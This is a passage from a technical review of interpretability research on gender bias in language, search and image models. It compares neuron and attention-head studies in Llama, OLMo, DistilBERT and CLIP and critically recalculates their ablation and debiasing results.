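All four neurons change sign between the two prompts, pushing towards "woman" for the nurse and "man" for the guard. According to the paper, the occupation activates the neurons in layers 11 and 14, L18H7 carries the signal to the last position, and the signal then activates deeper neurons such as the one in layer 20.

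The favoured words include "mother", "daughter" and "gentleman", which are gendered by definition. Switching these neurons off could therefore also damage correct uses of gender. Yu and Ananiadou did not test for this, but Veloso and Schütze did in other models.

General neurons also scored highly on both prompts, but they are active at a special marker that opens every input. Llama processes text from left to right, so activity at that position cannot depend on whether the sentence is about a nurse or a guard. These neurons are in layers 1 and 2, have very large activations, and do not promote any recognisable group of words. They score highly because they help activate the later neurons that predict the gendered word, as they do for many other predictions.

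Using more data doesn't filter out the general neurons. When Yu and Ananiadou averaged the scores over 1,000 CommonWords sentences, two were still among the top ten.

### Why two neurons can disable the model

Zeroing those two neurons (7003 and 4090 in layer 2) lowered accuracy on RACE, a reading comprehension test, from 63.5% to 31.5%, and arithmetic accuracy from 51.9% to 7.5%. To find out why, Yu and Ananiadou traced the prompt "3+5=", for which the damaged model outputs 1 instead of 8.

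| Neuron | Words it favours | Activity before | Activity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, no. 2258 | five, fifth | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Layer 12, no. 4072 | three, triple | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Layer 19, no. 5769 | eight, 8 | 3.79 | 0.48 |
| Layer 25, no. 7164 | six, eight | 8.43 | 3.97 |

A neuron's activity depends on how well the residual stream matches the pattern it detects, so removing a very large early contribution changes the match for all later neurons. Here two of them changed sign and suppressed the words they normally promote, and the neuron for "eight" lost most of its activity, which in turn changed the input to the layers above. By contrast, zeroing a layer 4 neuron that had scored highly for the nurse prompt changed the activity of the neurons in layers 11 and 12 by only 0.8% on average, and the answer stayed 8.

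*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team, had found the same weak point without studying bias. It identified a single weight in Llama-7B, in neuron 7003 of layer 2, which is one of the two general neurons (*the match is the author's own comparison of the two papers*). Zeroing this weight halved average accuracy on seven tasks, from 70.1% to 35.1%, while zeroing the 7,000 other largest weights lowered it only to 69.2%. The weight produces a very large value in the residual stream that persists through all later layers, and restoring that value recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

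The super weight results conflict with one part of Yu and Ananiadou's explanation, their suspicion that general neurons make common words more likely. Without the super weight, "the" became about twice as likely and the comma about ten times as likely, so the neuron seems to make the most common words less likely.

Some models have no weak point that is this easy to find. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models whose super weight positions were known. In five others, they zeroed the weights with the largest values and found no measurable effect. The size of a weight doesn't reliably predict damage, so anyone who edits neurons in a new model has to test for it.

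### Choosing 50 neurons out of 483,328

Yu and Ananiadou's editing method has three steps:

1. Use the scores to shortlist 150 neurons on CommonWords: 50 value neurons from MLP layers, 50 from attention heads, and 50 query neurons from MLP layers.
2. Exclude neurons that matter mainly at the opening marker, which removes the general neurons.
3. Switch off each remaining candidate in turn, measure the change in CommonWords bias and in arithmetic, and choose 50 neurons for the edit.

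The shortlist makes the causal test practical in Llama-7B, which has 483,328 neurons. The paper doesn't specify how the third step weighs a reduction in bias against a loss in arithmetic ability.

The table compares the method with four others on Llama-7B. ICAT is a combined score on StereoSet, with a maximum of 100. It rises when the model has less preference for stereotypes and when it more often prefers meaningful sentences to meaningless ones. The WinoGender column shows the entropy difference, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy in per cent.

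| Edit | ICAT | WinoGender | PIQA | ARC-Easy | RACE | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 0.95 | 78.8 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 51.9 |
| Full method | 61.6 | 0.81 | 78.8 | 70.5 | 63.5 | 52.0 |
| MLP neurons, by direct link to the predicted word | 59.1 | 0.95 | 78.7 | 70.5 | 63.5 | 52.0 |
| MLP neurons, by strongest activity | 62.8 | 1.16 | 68.3 | 50.7 | 31.5 | 7.2 |
| Value and query scores, without steps 2 and 3 | 70.4 | 0.73 | 53.2 | 25.4 | 28.5 | 2.0 |
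| Fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.63 | 76.6 | 62.6 | 55.5 | 54.2 |

Steps 2 and 3 keep the edit from breaking the model. Without them, the edit gets the best ICAT score in the table but leaves the model barely able to do anything else. Choosing the most active neurons gives almost the same RACE and arithmetic scores as zeroing only the two general neurons, so the most active neurons very probably include those two.

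The full method leaves general ability nearly intact, although arithmetic is not an independent check of this because step 3 uses it. The method reduces bias only slightly. If the model preferred meaningful sentences in 90% of cases both before and after editing, the ICAT gain would mean that its preference for stereotypes fell from 67.5% to 65.8% *(the author's own illustration)*.

The other four models give similar results. Across the five models, WinoGender differences fall by 6% to 19%. ICAT rises by at most 3.1 points and does not change in Llama 2. The largest loss on any ability test is 2.5 points, on ARC-Easy in Llama 3.

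Yu and Ananiadou fine-tuned the models on 1,000 CommonWords sentences with the gender reversed, such as "The nurse is a man". This reduced bias more than the neuron edit did on both tests in all five models, but it lowered ARC-Easy accuracy by 2 to 8 points. Their conclusion that the neuron edit outperforms fine-tuning therefore holds only for the balance between bias and ability, and a developer who needs a large reduction in bias would not get it from editing these 50 neurons.

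### The layer depends on the score

Other ways of scoring neurons point to different layers. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) identifies MLP neurons that respond mainly to feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences. On the larger of its two datasets, most of these neurons are in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two competing scores picked more neurons in later layers of the same models. Switching off the early neurons for the two genders other than the target changed the share of gendered words in rewritten sentences by less than one percentage point, so these neurons have only a weak influence on the output.

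Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, found the strongest signal in the last layer instead. They studied Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, a model trained largely on Spanish. Their prompts come in pairs that differ in one attribute, such as "A man approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed" and the same text with "woman". Each MLP neuron gets the score

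BiasScore = average over all pairs of | mean activity on prompt 1 − mean activity on prompt 2 |

The average score peaks in the final layer for all three models, in English and Spanish, and for all five categories tested: age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion. Differences in scale between neurons may partly explain the disagreement with the early-layer result. BiasScore uses raw activity, so a neuron whose values are always large can get a high score from a proportionally small difference, whereas You and colleagues adjust for each neuron's normal variation.

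Gender produces the weakest signal of the five categories, 3 to 11 times weaker than the strongest, and its top neurons are spread over the most layers. It may therefore be a harder target for this method than religion or age.

### Neurons that amplify bias and neurons that restrain it

Martra and colleagues then zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is that the text doesn't say. Others contain enough information to answer. A positive bias score means that errors lean towards the stereotype, and a negative one that they lean against it. These are the results for religion, in per cent:

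| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons lowers bias on the ambiguous questions, but zeroing 40 raises it above the starting point. In the larger model, zeroing 20 neurons is enough to reverse the bias on the clear questions. Martra and colleagues attribute this to the absolute value in their score, which measures how strongly a neuron reacts but not which way it pushes the output. The selected sets would then include both neurons that amplify a stereotype and ones that suppress it.

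Suppose, with invented numbers, that neuron A subtracts 4 points from a model's bias, B adds 3 and C adds 2, and that these effects add up. A score that ignores sign ranks them A, B, C. Deleting A raises the bias by 4 points, deleting A and B raises it by 1, and deleting all three lowers it by 1, so the outcome depends on how many neurons the developer deletes. Deleting only B and C would lower the bias by 5 points.

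Generated text shows more directly that zeroing the same five race-related neurons in Llama-3.2-1B can either reduce or increase bias. In one example, a police officer threatened to shoot a Black man before the edit and wanted to search him after it. In another, neighbours were merely wrong about where a Latino family came from before the edit, but hated the family for not being white after it.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because Martra and colleagues did not measure the direction of each neuron's effect. The changes are also small. All the scores for ambiguous questions in the table are multiples of 1/600, which suggests about 600 questions, so the drop from 5.33% to 3.67% could come from a net change of five to ten answers *(the author's own calculation)*. There is even less evidence for gender, because Martra and colleagues zeroed gender neurons only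 in Salamandra-2B and published example sentences but no gender bias score for the edited model.

Across four edits of Llama-3.2-1B, the model kept an average of 99.49% of its original performance on five general-ability benchmarks. The abstract gives this figure for edits of up to 40 neurons, but each of the four edits zeroed only 5 or 20. The paper reports no general-ability scores for the edit that reversed the religion bias in the 3B model.

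The lesson for developers is to find out what a neuron does to the output before deleting it. Yu and Ananiadou's third step checks this for each neuron separately, but not for combinations of neurons. Martra and colleagues propose a signed score, based on prompts whose biased answer is known in advance. They would then weaken or strengthen each neuron instead of zeroing it.

Two other teams work on neurons that may help a model avoid bias. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN Debias*, find these neurons by contrasting cases where the model gives a biased answer with cases where it successfully corrects itself, and then train them. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, look for neurons that help the model answer questions such as whether it is biased to believe that one race is better at solving problems. They multiply the activity of these neurons whenever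 the model runs. On tests of gender, race and religious bias in two Llama models and one Qwen model, they report that their method had the best average rank among eight methods, with little loss of reasoning ability. They also report that a competing method that deletes bias neurons substantially damaged reasoning.

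## Gender signals in the attention heads of a search model and an image model

The models discussed so far all predict text, but transformers also rank search results and classify images. Two studies looked for the attention heads that carry gender information in these other models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) used patching on search models. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) used a method that needs less computation, scoring every head in an image model from a single run.

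### Scoring heads without rerunning the model

The method that takes less compute works because the residual stream is a sum. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) developed it for CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has one transformer for images and one for text, and training pushes an image's vector towards its caption's vector. To classify a photo, a researcher writes a short text for each option, such as "An image of a doctor", and picks the text whose vector is most similar to the photo's.

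Let t be the vector of one such text, and P the matrix that converts the image transformer's output to the same length. The match between photo and text is then

t · P(start) + Σ t · P(output of each head) + Σ t · P(output of each MLP layer)

Each head's term in this sum is its score for that text. One run per photo gives the terms for all heads, and a researcher can then leave out a head's term and add up the rest. The transformer rescales its final vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector. Gandelsman and colleagues record this amount during the run and treat it as fixed, so the sum is exact only for the unmodified model.

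Like Yu and Ananiadou's logit-based score, a head's term misses the head's effects through later components. In an example with invented numbers, a model is given a photo of a female doctor, and its match with "nurse" is subtracted from its match with "doctor". Head A in the last layer contributes −3 and everything else contributes 1, so the total is −2 and the model answers "nurse". Head B in an earlier layer contributes 0, but A reads B's output, which encodes that the person is a woman. Leaving out B's term doesn't change the total, but switching B off and rerunning the model could reduce A's term to 0, which would change the answer to "doctor".

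Gandelsman and colleagues call a head's term its "direct effect," but Pearl's direct effect requires a change of input, so "direct contribution" is clearer. They found that direct contributions come mostly from the last four attention layers. In the large version of CLIP, replacing the direct contributions of all MLP layers with their averages lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photos, only from 75.3% to 74.1%. The test did not change the MLP outputs that later heads receive, so the MLP layers may still matter a great deal.

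### Tracing gendered words through search models

Chen and colleagues studied five search models: three versions of DistilBERT, one of BERT and one of MiniLM. Each model turns the query and each document into a vector, and ranks documents by the dot product of their vectors with the query's. Three of the five represent a document by the vector at an extra position at the start of the text, and the other two average the vectors at all positions.

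The test documents come from Grep-BiasIR, a dataset with 118 gender-neutral queries. Each query has a relevant and an irrelevant document, and each document has male, female and neutral versions. For the query "career opportunities nurse", the relevant document recommends nursing as a career for "Women", "Men" or "You". In all five models, many documents get about the same score in every version. Where the scores differ, gendered versions tend to score lower than neutral ones, and female versions lower than male ones.

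Chen and colleagues patched activity from the higher-scoring version of a document into the lower-scoring one, whichever gender that was. Their results therefore show which parts react to gendered words, and not which parts favour men. They measured the effect of a patch on the score s as

effect = (s_patched − s_low) / √(1 + (s_high − s_low)²)

The denominator stops pairs with nearly equal scores from dominating the average. It also makes the effect depend on the size of the gap, not just the share of it that a patch closes. Closing the whole gap gives an effect of 0.71 if the gap is 1, but only 0.10 if the gap is 0.1.

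Patching at the gendered word has an effect even before the first layer, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the gender signal is already in the input embeddings. The experiment's design guarantees this effect, as it did for GPT-2's embedding layer. The results in later layers are more informative. In DistilBERT trained on question-answer pairs, which uses the opening position, the effect moves from the gendered word to that position, but in the DistilBERT version that averages all positions, it stays at the word.

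Chen and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible. They replaced one head's output, recomputed the later MLP layers, recorded the resulting vector at the top of the network, and then measured the score using that vector. This measurement includes effects that pass through later MLP layers, which the direct contribution omits. They then repeated the procedure with the strongest heads as the target to find the earlier heads that feed into them.

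In the DistilBERT models, five of the 72 heads stand out: 5.3 and 5.11 in the last layer and, more weakly, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.10 in the layer before. The effect is more widely spread in MiniLM. In BERT, the search selects heads 3 and 11 of the last layer, the same numbers as in DistilBERT's last layer. The two results are not fully independent, because DistilBERT's developers initialised it with every second layer of BERT, and it may have inherited these heads.

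### Gender and topic in the same heads

Replacing the outputs of these heads with their averages shrank the score differences, most of all between male and female versions. But the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions remained. In those cases the query also contained the neutral word, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?". Chen and colleagues conclude that the ablation failed there because the heads carry a term-matching signal as well as a gender signal.

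That explanation is hard to follow. If the heads carried the match on "partner", averaging their outputs should have weakened it and narrowed the gap. The remaining gap is easier to explain if the match reaches the document's vector at least partly by another route.

The attention patterns are better evidence for a double role. The heads put more weight on words that the document shares with the query when the document is relevant than when it is irrelevant. They probably pick out words that are central to the document's topic, which a relevant query tends to share. "Women" could be such a word in an article on careers for women. The heads cannot be comparing the document with the query, because the model encodes the two separately.

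Chen and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activity while it runs. The vector is the average difference in activity between two versions of the documents, multiplied by a number between −5 and 5. Adding it to the embedding of the gendered word moved the difference between male and female versions towards zero, whether the number was positive or negative. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether this neutralises the gender signal or only adds noise that obscures the word. Adding the vector to the located heads in the last layer had a more controlled effect, with one sign favouring female versions and the other favouring male ones.

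They did not measure ranking quality after either the ablation or the steering. They only warn that steering could disturb term matching if the gender and term-matching signals do not lie in separate directions. Every query in their dataset also comes with an irrelevant document, so a simple check would be to count how often the relevant document still scores higher.

### Labelling the heads of an image model with words

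Yasser and colleagues did measure how removing heads affected the model's performance. They studied a large CLIP image encoder with 24 layers of 16 heads, using 25,416 photos from FACET, a dataset that labels the people in each photo by occupation, gender and age. The model chose the correct occupation from 42 options 64.3% of the time, but it misclassified 78% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of the male doctors.

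To find out what a head responds to, they used TextSpan, a method from Gandelsman and colleagues:

1. Record the head's output for many photos.
2. Compare these outputs with about 3,500 short descriptions, and choose the description whose match varies most from photo to photo.
3. Remove that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions.
4. Repeat to find the next description.

The first descriptions for one head are all colours, and those for another are numbers of objects. Yasser and colleagues added the 42 occupations and six terms for gender and age to the list, so that a head could be labelled with these instead of the general descriptions. Head L23H4, in the last layer, then got labels such as "A photo of a woman". The first two labels for L21H2 were already "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man" in the 2023 study, before anyone added demographic terms.

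Yasser and colleagues used the labels to check a separate ranking of heads. For each occupation, they averaged a head's output over all photos and measured how similar this average was to the text vectors for the occupation and for each gender. They flagged heads whose average was clearly closer to one gender term and also had some similarity to the occupation. But the average partly reflects who is in the photos. The craftsman photos show 598 men and 158 women, so a head that detects gender will tend to be closer to the male term there even if it doesn't contribute to the model's errors.

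The ranking needs two thresholds. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations and kept the one that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy. They made this choice using the same photos as for the final results. This left four heads for gender: L21H2, L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4.

### Removing four heads from CLIP

To remove a head, Yasser and colleagues replaced its direct contribution with the average of that contribution over all photos, without recomputing the later layers. Only one MLP layer follows L23H4, so this should matter little for that head, but the results for the other three heads could change if the later layers were recomputed.

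The table shows the predictions for photos of doctors, in per cent. Cramér's V measures how strongly the predicted occupation depends on gender, from 0 (not at all) to 1.

| Heads removed | Cramér's V | Men called doctor | Men called nurse | Women called doctor | Women called nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 37.2 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.2 |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 26.3 | 60.9 |
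| L21H2 | 0.355 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 14.0 | 74.3 |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 37.8 | 38.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.8 |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 29.6 | 55.3 |

L23H4 has by far the largest effect. Removing all four heads more than doubles the share of female doctors that the model recognises as doctors, and hardly changes the results for men. The model still labels more than half of the female doctors as nurses.

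The gain for doctors comes with a drop of 5.4 percentage points in the model's accuracy on nurses. The gender signal had been helping the model recognise nurses, and it had correctly identified 83% of the women but only 45% of the men. Yasser and colleagues do not report how much of the drop is among women and how much among men. For craftsmen, the share of women recognised rises from 31.6% to 41.1% and the share of men falls from 41.5% to 38.6%, so a gap of ten points in favour of men becomes a small gap in favour of women. Because most of the photos show men, the model recognises slightly fewer craftsmen overall *(the author's own calculation)*.

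Removing the heads raises accuracy over all 42 occupations from 64.30% to 64.72%. Removing random sets of four heads from the same layers lowers it to 64.16% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. The rise is weak evidence that removing the heads helps, because the choice of thresholds had already ruled out any fall. Among the 19 occupations with a statistically significant gender difference, accuracy improves in 11, declines in seven and stays the same in one.

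The overall bias figure, a Cramér's V of 0.381, falls to 0.362, while random removal leaves it unchanged. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but it is unclear what the figure measures. Yasser and colleagues describe it as an average over the 19 occupations with significant differences. The five highest values among these are 0.450, 0.399, 0.298, 0.279 and 0.255, so the average could be at most 0.28, well below 0.381 *(again the author's calculation)*. If the figure instead pools all photos, it also reflects how many men and women the dataset contains in each occupation, and even a perfect classifier would not score 0.

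The same procedure was much less effective for age. Removing three heads lowered the overall age figure only from 0.224 to 0.222 and slightly increased the bias for guards, the occupation with the largest age difference. One of the three was L23H4, so this head may respond to people's appearance more generally. Yasser and colleagues suggest that age bias is spread more widely through the model, but they leave open whether their ranking is worse at finding it.

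### Removing a head or strengthening another

The CLIP results show that a developer can remove a few gender-related heads without lowering overall accuracy, but the loss for nurses shows that those heads carry some useful information. Removing heads is probably riskier in the search models, although no comparable result exists for them. The five DistilBERT heads are 7% of the model's 72, while the four CLIP heads are about 1% of 384, and the DistilBERT heads also seem to pass on what a document is about.

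Yasser and colleagues regard removal as a way to test what a head does, and advise against using it as a repair. They describe their work as the first of its kind, but overlook an earlier study that suggests an alternative, *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Using photos that go against a stereotype, Yeo, Mao and colleagues compared the heads' direct contributions when the model was wrong and when it was right. They classed heads that mattered more in the wrong answers as biased and heads that mattered more in the right answers as useful. They then replaced the biased heads' outputs with their averages. In the useful heads, they strengthened the directions that distinguish one occupation from another, which they derived from descriptions written by GPT-4o.

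They tested this on artificial photos of people in 152 occupations. In a CLIP model of the same size as Yasser and colleagues', the accuracy gap between men and women averaged 54.7 percentage points across the ten most biased occupations. Averaging out the biased heads reduced it to 43.7, strengthening the useful heads reduced it to 24.8, and doing both reduced it to 18.0. Most of the improvement came from strengthening the useful heads, which gave the model more information about the occupation. Applying both steps to random heads also narrowed this gap, to 35.3 points, but widened the average gap across all occupations from 12.9 to 14.6.

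A search model would need a more selective repair, because gender is sometimes relevant to the search. Chen and colleagues exclude queries such as "ovarian cancer", for which documents about women should rank higher. A repair that made the model ignore all gendered words would worsen the results for such queries.

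## Stereotypes and factual gender in the same components of Llama 3.1 and OLMo

In text models, too, a repair should remove stereotypes and leave factual gender alone. This is easier if the model handles the two in separate components. Veloso and Schütze looked for such a separation in Llama-3.1-8B and in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They concluded that the two kinds of gender are severely entangled, and that switching off neurons (here, hidden units of the MLP layers) is therefore an unreliable repair.

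### A grid of prompts

Their dataset, GKnow, sorts prompts by what the model can infer gender from and by what it has to predict. Either can be a pronoun, a gender word (man, woman, male, female), a name, a factual noun such as "sister", or a stereotyped word. Leaving out the cases where both are of the same type gives 20 tasks, eight of which involve a stereotype. The circuit analysis concentrates on two kinds of prediction:

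| Gender inferred from | Predict a pronoun | Predict a gender word |
|---|---|---|
| pronoun | – | She identifies as → female |
| gender word | The woman is nice, isn't → she | – |
| name | Mary is nice, isn't → she | Mary identifies as → female |
| factual noun | The sister is nice, isn't → she | The sister identifies as → female |
| stereotyped word | The nurse is nice, isn't → she | The nurse identifies as → female |

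The gender-word prompts are questions, such as "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:". The stereotyped words are 40 occupations and 62 adjectives. Veloso and Schütze leave the other three kinds of prediction out of the main analysis because the expected word has an average probability of at most about 0.2% in those cases.

### Scoring an edge with five gradients

To find the circuit for each task, they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, which had performed best at finding circuits in the benchmark *MIB* (2025). The method needs a corrupted copy of every prompt, with the gender of the subject reversed. It then scores the edge from component u to component v as

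score(u, v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z_v, summed over k = 1 to m

Here z is the word embeddings of the original prompt and z′ those of the corrupted one, while z_u and z′_u are the outputs of component u in the two runs. L measures the model's output, and the derivative is the sensitivity of L to the input of v. With m = 5, the method computes this sensitivity at five blends of the two prompts, containing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the original, and averages the results.

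*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced the averaging because a single gradient can be zero at an edge that matters. Suppose a signal has the value 10 in the original prompt and 0 in the corrupted one, and the output rises with the signal up to 5 and then stays flat. Replacing 10 with 0 lowers the output by 5. But the gradient at 10 is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient would give the edge a score of zero. At the five blends, the signal is 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average of 0.4 by the change of −10 gives an estimate of −4, which is much closer to the true change of −5.

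Veloso and Schütze kept the 10,000 highest-scoring edges, then 20,000, and so on, until the circuit alone recovered at least 80% of the full model's behaviour. Even 100,000 edges are less than 7% of the total.

### One circuit on another task

They compared the circuits by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour on one task that the circuit from another task recovers. In the table, the arrow points from the source of gender to the prediction.

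| Circuit found on | Tested on | Shared edges, Llama | Faithfulness, Llama | Faithfulness, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| factual noun → pronoun | stereotype → pronoun | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| stereotype → pronoun | factual noun → pronoun | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| factual noun → gender word | stereotype → gender word | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| stereotype → gender word | factual noun → gender word | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
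| stereotype → gender word | pronoun → gender word | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| pronoun → gender word | stereotype → gender word | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The circuit that Llama uses to answer "female" for a nurse fully recovers the model's ability to answer "female" for "she", while the circuit found on the pronoun task itself recovers 91%. Veloso and Schütze present this as a prime example of entanglement.

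In the reverse test, the circuit from the pronoun task recovers much less, only 42% of the behaviour on stereotypes. The two circuits share 8% of their edges. A difference in size could explain both numbers. If the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one, an 8% overlap would mean that the larger had about twelve times as many edges *(the author's own illustration)*. A circuit that large may recover the behaviour on an easy task because it contains most of what any gender question requires.

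### Zeroing 50 neurons

For the repair test, Veloso and Schütze selected neurons using the task of predicting a gender word from a stereotype. They scored each neuron by integrated gradients, raising its activity from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the expected word, instead of following Yu and Ananiadou's selection steps. They then zeroed the 10 or 50 highest-scoring neurons.

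The next table shows how the probability divides between the expected answer, the opposite gender and a neutral answer ("they" or "person"). Each cell gives the share with 0, 10 and 50 neurons zeroed. The shares are scaled to add up to 100%, so they are higher than the raw probabilities. On the stereotype questions, Llama's raw probability for the expected gender word is only about 10%.

| Model and prompts | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
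|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotypical | 67.7 → 63.6 → 47.0 | 28.9 → 26.4 → 23.8 | 3.4 → 10.0 → 29.2 |
| Llama, factual | 91.5 → 90.1 → 79.9 | 7.2 → 7.9 → 12.4 | 1.3 → 2.0 → 7.8 |
| OLMo, stereotypical | 63.7 → 56.3 → 56.3 | 26.6 → 29.2 → 31.1 | 9.7 → 14.6 → 12.6 |
| OLMo, factual | 90.1 → 85.5 → 82.8 | 8.0 → 11.4 → 13.5 | 2.0 → 3.1 → 3.7 |

Zeroing 50 neurons lowers the probability of Llama's expected answer on stereotypical prompts by about 21 points and that of the opposite gender by another 5, and the neutral answer gains all of it. This shift is welcome in a sentence like "The nurse said that they", but "they" doesn't fit after "isn't" or "doesn't", which end 20 of the 41 pronoun templates, and "person" doesn't answer a question about gender.

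In OLMo, the stereotypical and factual prompts both lose about 7 points. Going from 10 to 50 neurons does not reduce stereotypes further, but it causes another 3-point loss on factual gender.

The repair looks even worse when measured by the ratio of expected to opposite answers, the inverse of the 2020 bias ratio. In Llama, this ratio falls only from 2.3 to 2.0 on stereotypical prompts, but from 12.8 to 6.5 on factual ones. In OLMo, it falls from 2.4 to 1.8 on stereotypical prompts and from 11.3 to 6.1 on factual ones. These are ratios of the published averages *(the author's own calculation)*, so the average ratio per prompt could differ. The edit seems to weaken the factual association of "sister" with female more than the stereotypical association of "nurse" with female.

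The result also depends on how the experimenter switches the neurons off. Setting the 50 neurons to their average does less damage than setting them to zero in Llama, where the factual share falls only to 88.2%, but far more in OLMo, where it falls from 90.1% to 57.5%.

Zeroing 50 random neurons has no significant effect. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed only the neurons unique to the stereotype set, the stereotypical share in Llama rose slightly, from 67.7% to 68.0%. The neurons that affect the stereotype are therefore mostly also involved in other gender tasks.

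### How a bias benchmark would miss the damage

The problem is clearest on DiFair, a dataset of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit. In one part, the sentences give no clue to gender, so a large gap between masculine and feminine words indicates bias. In the other, they include a clue, such as a pronoun or a name, so a large gap is correct. Zeroing 50 neurons in Llama reduces both gaps by two thirds, the first from 6.5 to 2.2 points and the second from 45.6 to 15.3. A developer who tested only the first part would report a large reduction in bias without knowing that the model's correct use of gender had fallen by the same proportion.

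The edit looks mildly successful on StereoSet, which has no factual part. The stereotypical completion's share falls from 65.3% to 62.6% in Llama and from 65.6% to 61.4% in OLMo, and the anti-stereotypical completion's share rises a little.

These two checks are small, because Veloso and Schütze kept only sentences that end with the missing word. That left 104 sentences from StereoSet, and 63 neutral and 49 gendered ones from DiFair. In Llama, the changes on StereoSet are not statistically significant, and the number of sentences where the model prefers the stereotypical word falls only from 68 to 63. The main test is not large either, since the published percentages imply 80 stereotypical and 182 factual prompts *(the author's own calculation)*.

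### A shared source or a shared last step?

The ablation results show that zeroing these neurons damages factual gender, but not why. An early component might add "female" to the vector at both "nurse" and "sister", in which case the stereotype and the fact have a common source. Or separate components might add it at each word, and one late component might turn every "female" signal into "she". In the second case, a developer could still remove the stereotype by editing the earlier component that adds "female" at "nurse".

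Much of the evidence fits the idea that stereotypes and factual gender share a last step. Circuits found on pronoun tasks recover an average of 85% of the behaviour on pronoun tasks but only 46% on gender-word tasks *(the author's own averages for Llama)*. The pattern is stronger in the neurons. Of the 100 top neurons for predicting a gender word from a stereotype, 57 are also among the top 100 for predicting a gender word from a factual noun, but only 9 are among the top 100 for predicting a pronoun from a stereotype. In OLMo the corresponding numbers are 76 and 22. If the two stereotype tasks drew on a common store of beliefs about nurses, and if these neurons contained it, the overlap between those two tasks should be much higher.

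Some of these neurons may not encode gender at all. Three that appear in all four of Llama's pronoun tasks promote "him" or "his" at one extreme and "he" at the other, so they seem to separate grammatical forms of the pronoun rather than men from women. In OLMo, zeroing the top five neurons for predicting a pronoun from a stereotype reduced the number of personal pronouns among the ten most likely words from 308 to 130, summed over the prompts. Base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. The edit made the model less likely to produce any pronoun, which can improve a stereotype score without changing the stereotype.

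All four tasks predict the same gender words, but this shared last step doesn't fully explain the overlap between them. The stereotype task shares 57 of its top 100 neurons with the task that starts from factual nouns, but only 28 with the one that starts from pronouns and 22 with the one that starts from names. Llama therefore seems to process "nurse" and "sister" alike in some way that doesn't apply to "she" or "Mary". This could be a common source of gender information, or simply the processing that any noun needs.

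The circuit overlaps are weaker evidence than they look, partly because of the choice of corrupted prompts. For both factual nouns and stereotypes, Veloso and Schütze replaced a female subject with "male" and a male one with "woman", or with another factual noun if the length didn't match. The search on "nurse" therefore also picks up components that respond to the factual gender of "male", as in the 2020 neuron test, so the method itself produces some overlap with the factual circuit. The neuron scores avoid this problem because they compare each neuron's activity with zero instead of with its activity on a corrupted prompt.

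The other reason is that circuits for unrelated tasks also overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. At the level of heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 points more than switching off another task's circuit. Measured in components instead of edges, the overlap between Llama's factual-noun and stereotype circuits in GKnow is 0.66 for pronouns and 0.84 for gender words. The two studies built their circuits differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but 0.66 is not obviously more than two unrelated tasks would share. A circuit for a task without gender, such as arithmetic, would have given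 Veloso and Schütze a baseline.

Li and Subramani found that circuits made of single neurons are much more specific and overlap only between closely related tasks. The 57 shared neurons are therefore stronger evidence than the circuits. They make it likely that stereotypes and factual gender share components late in the computation, but a common source is still unproven.

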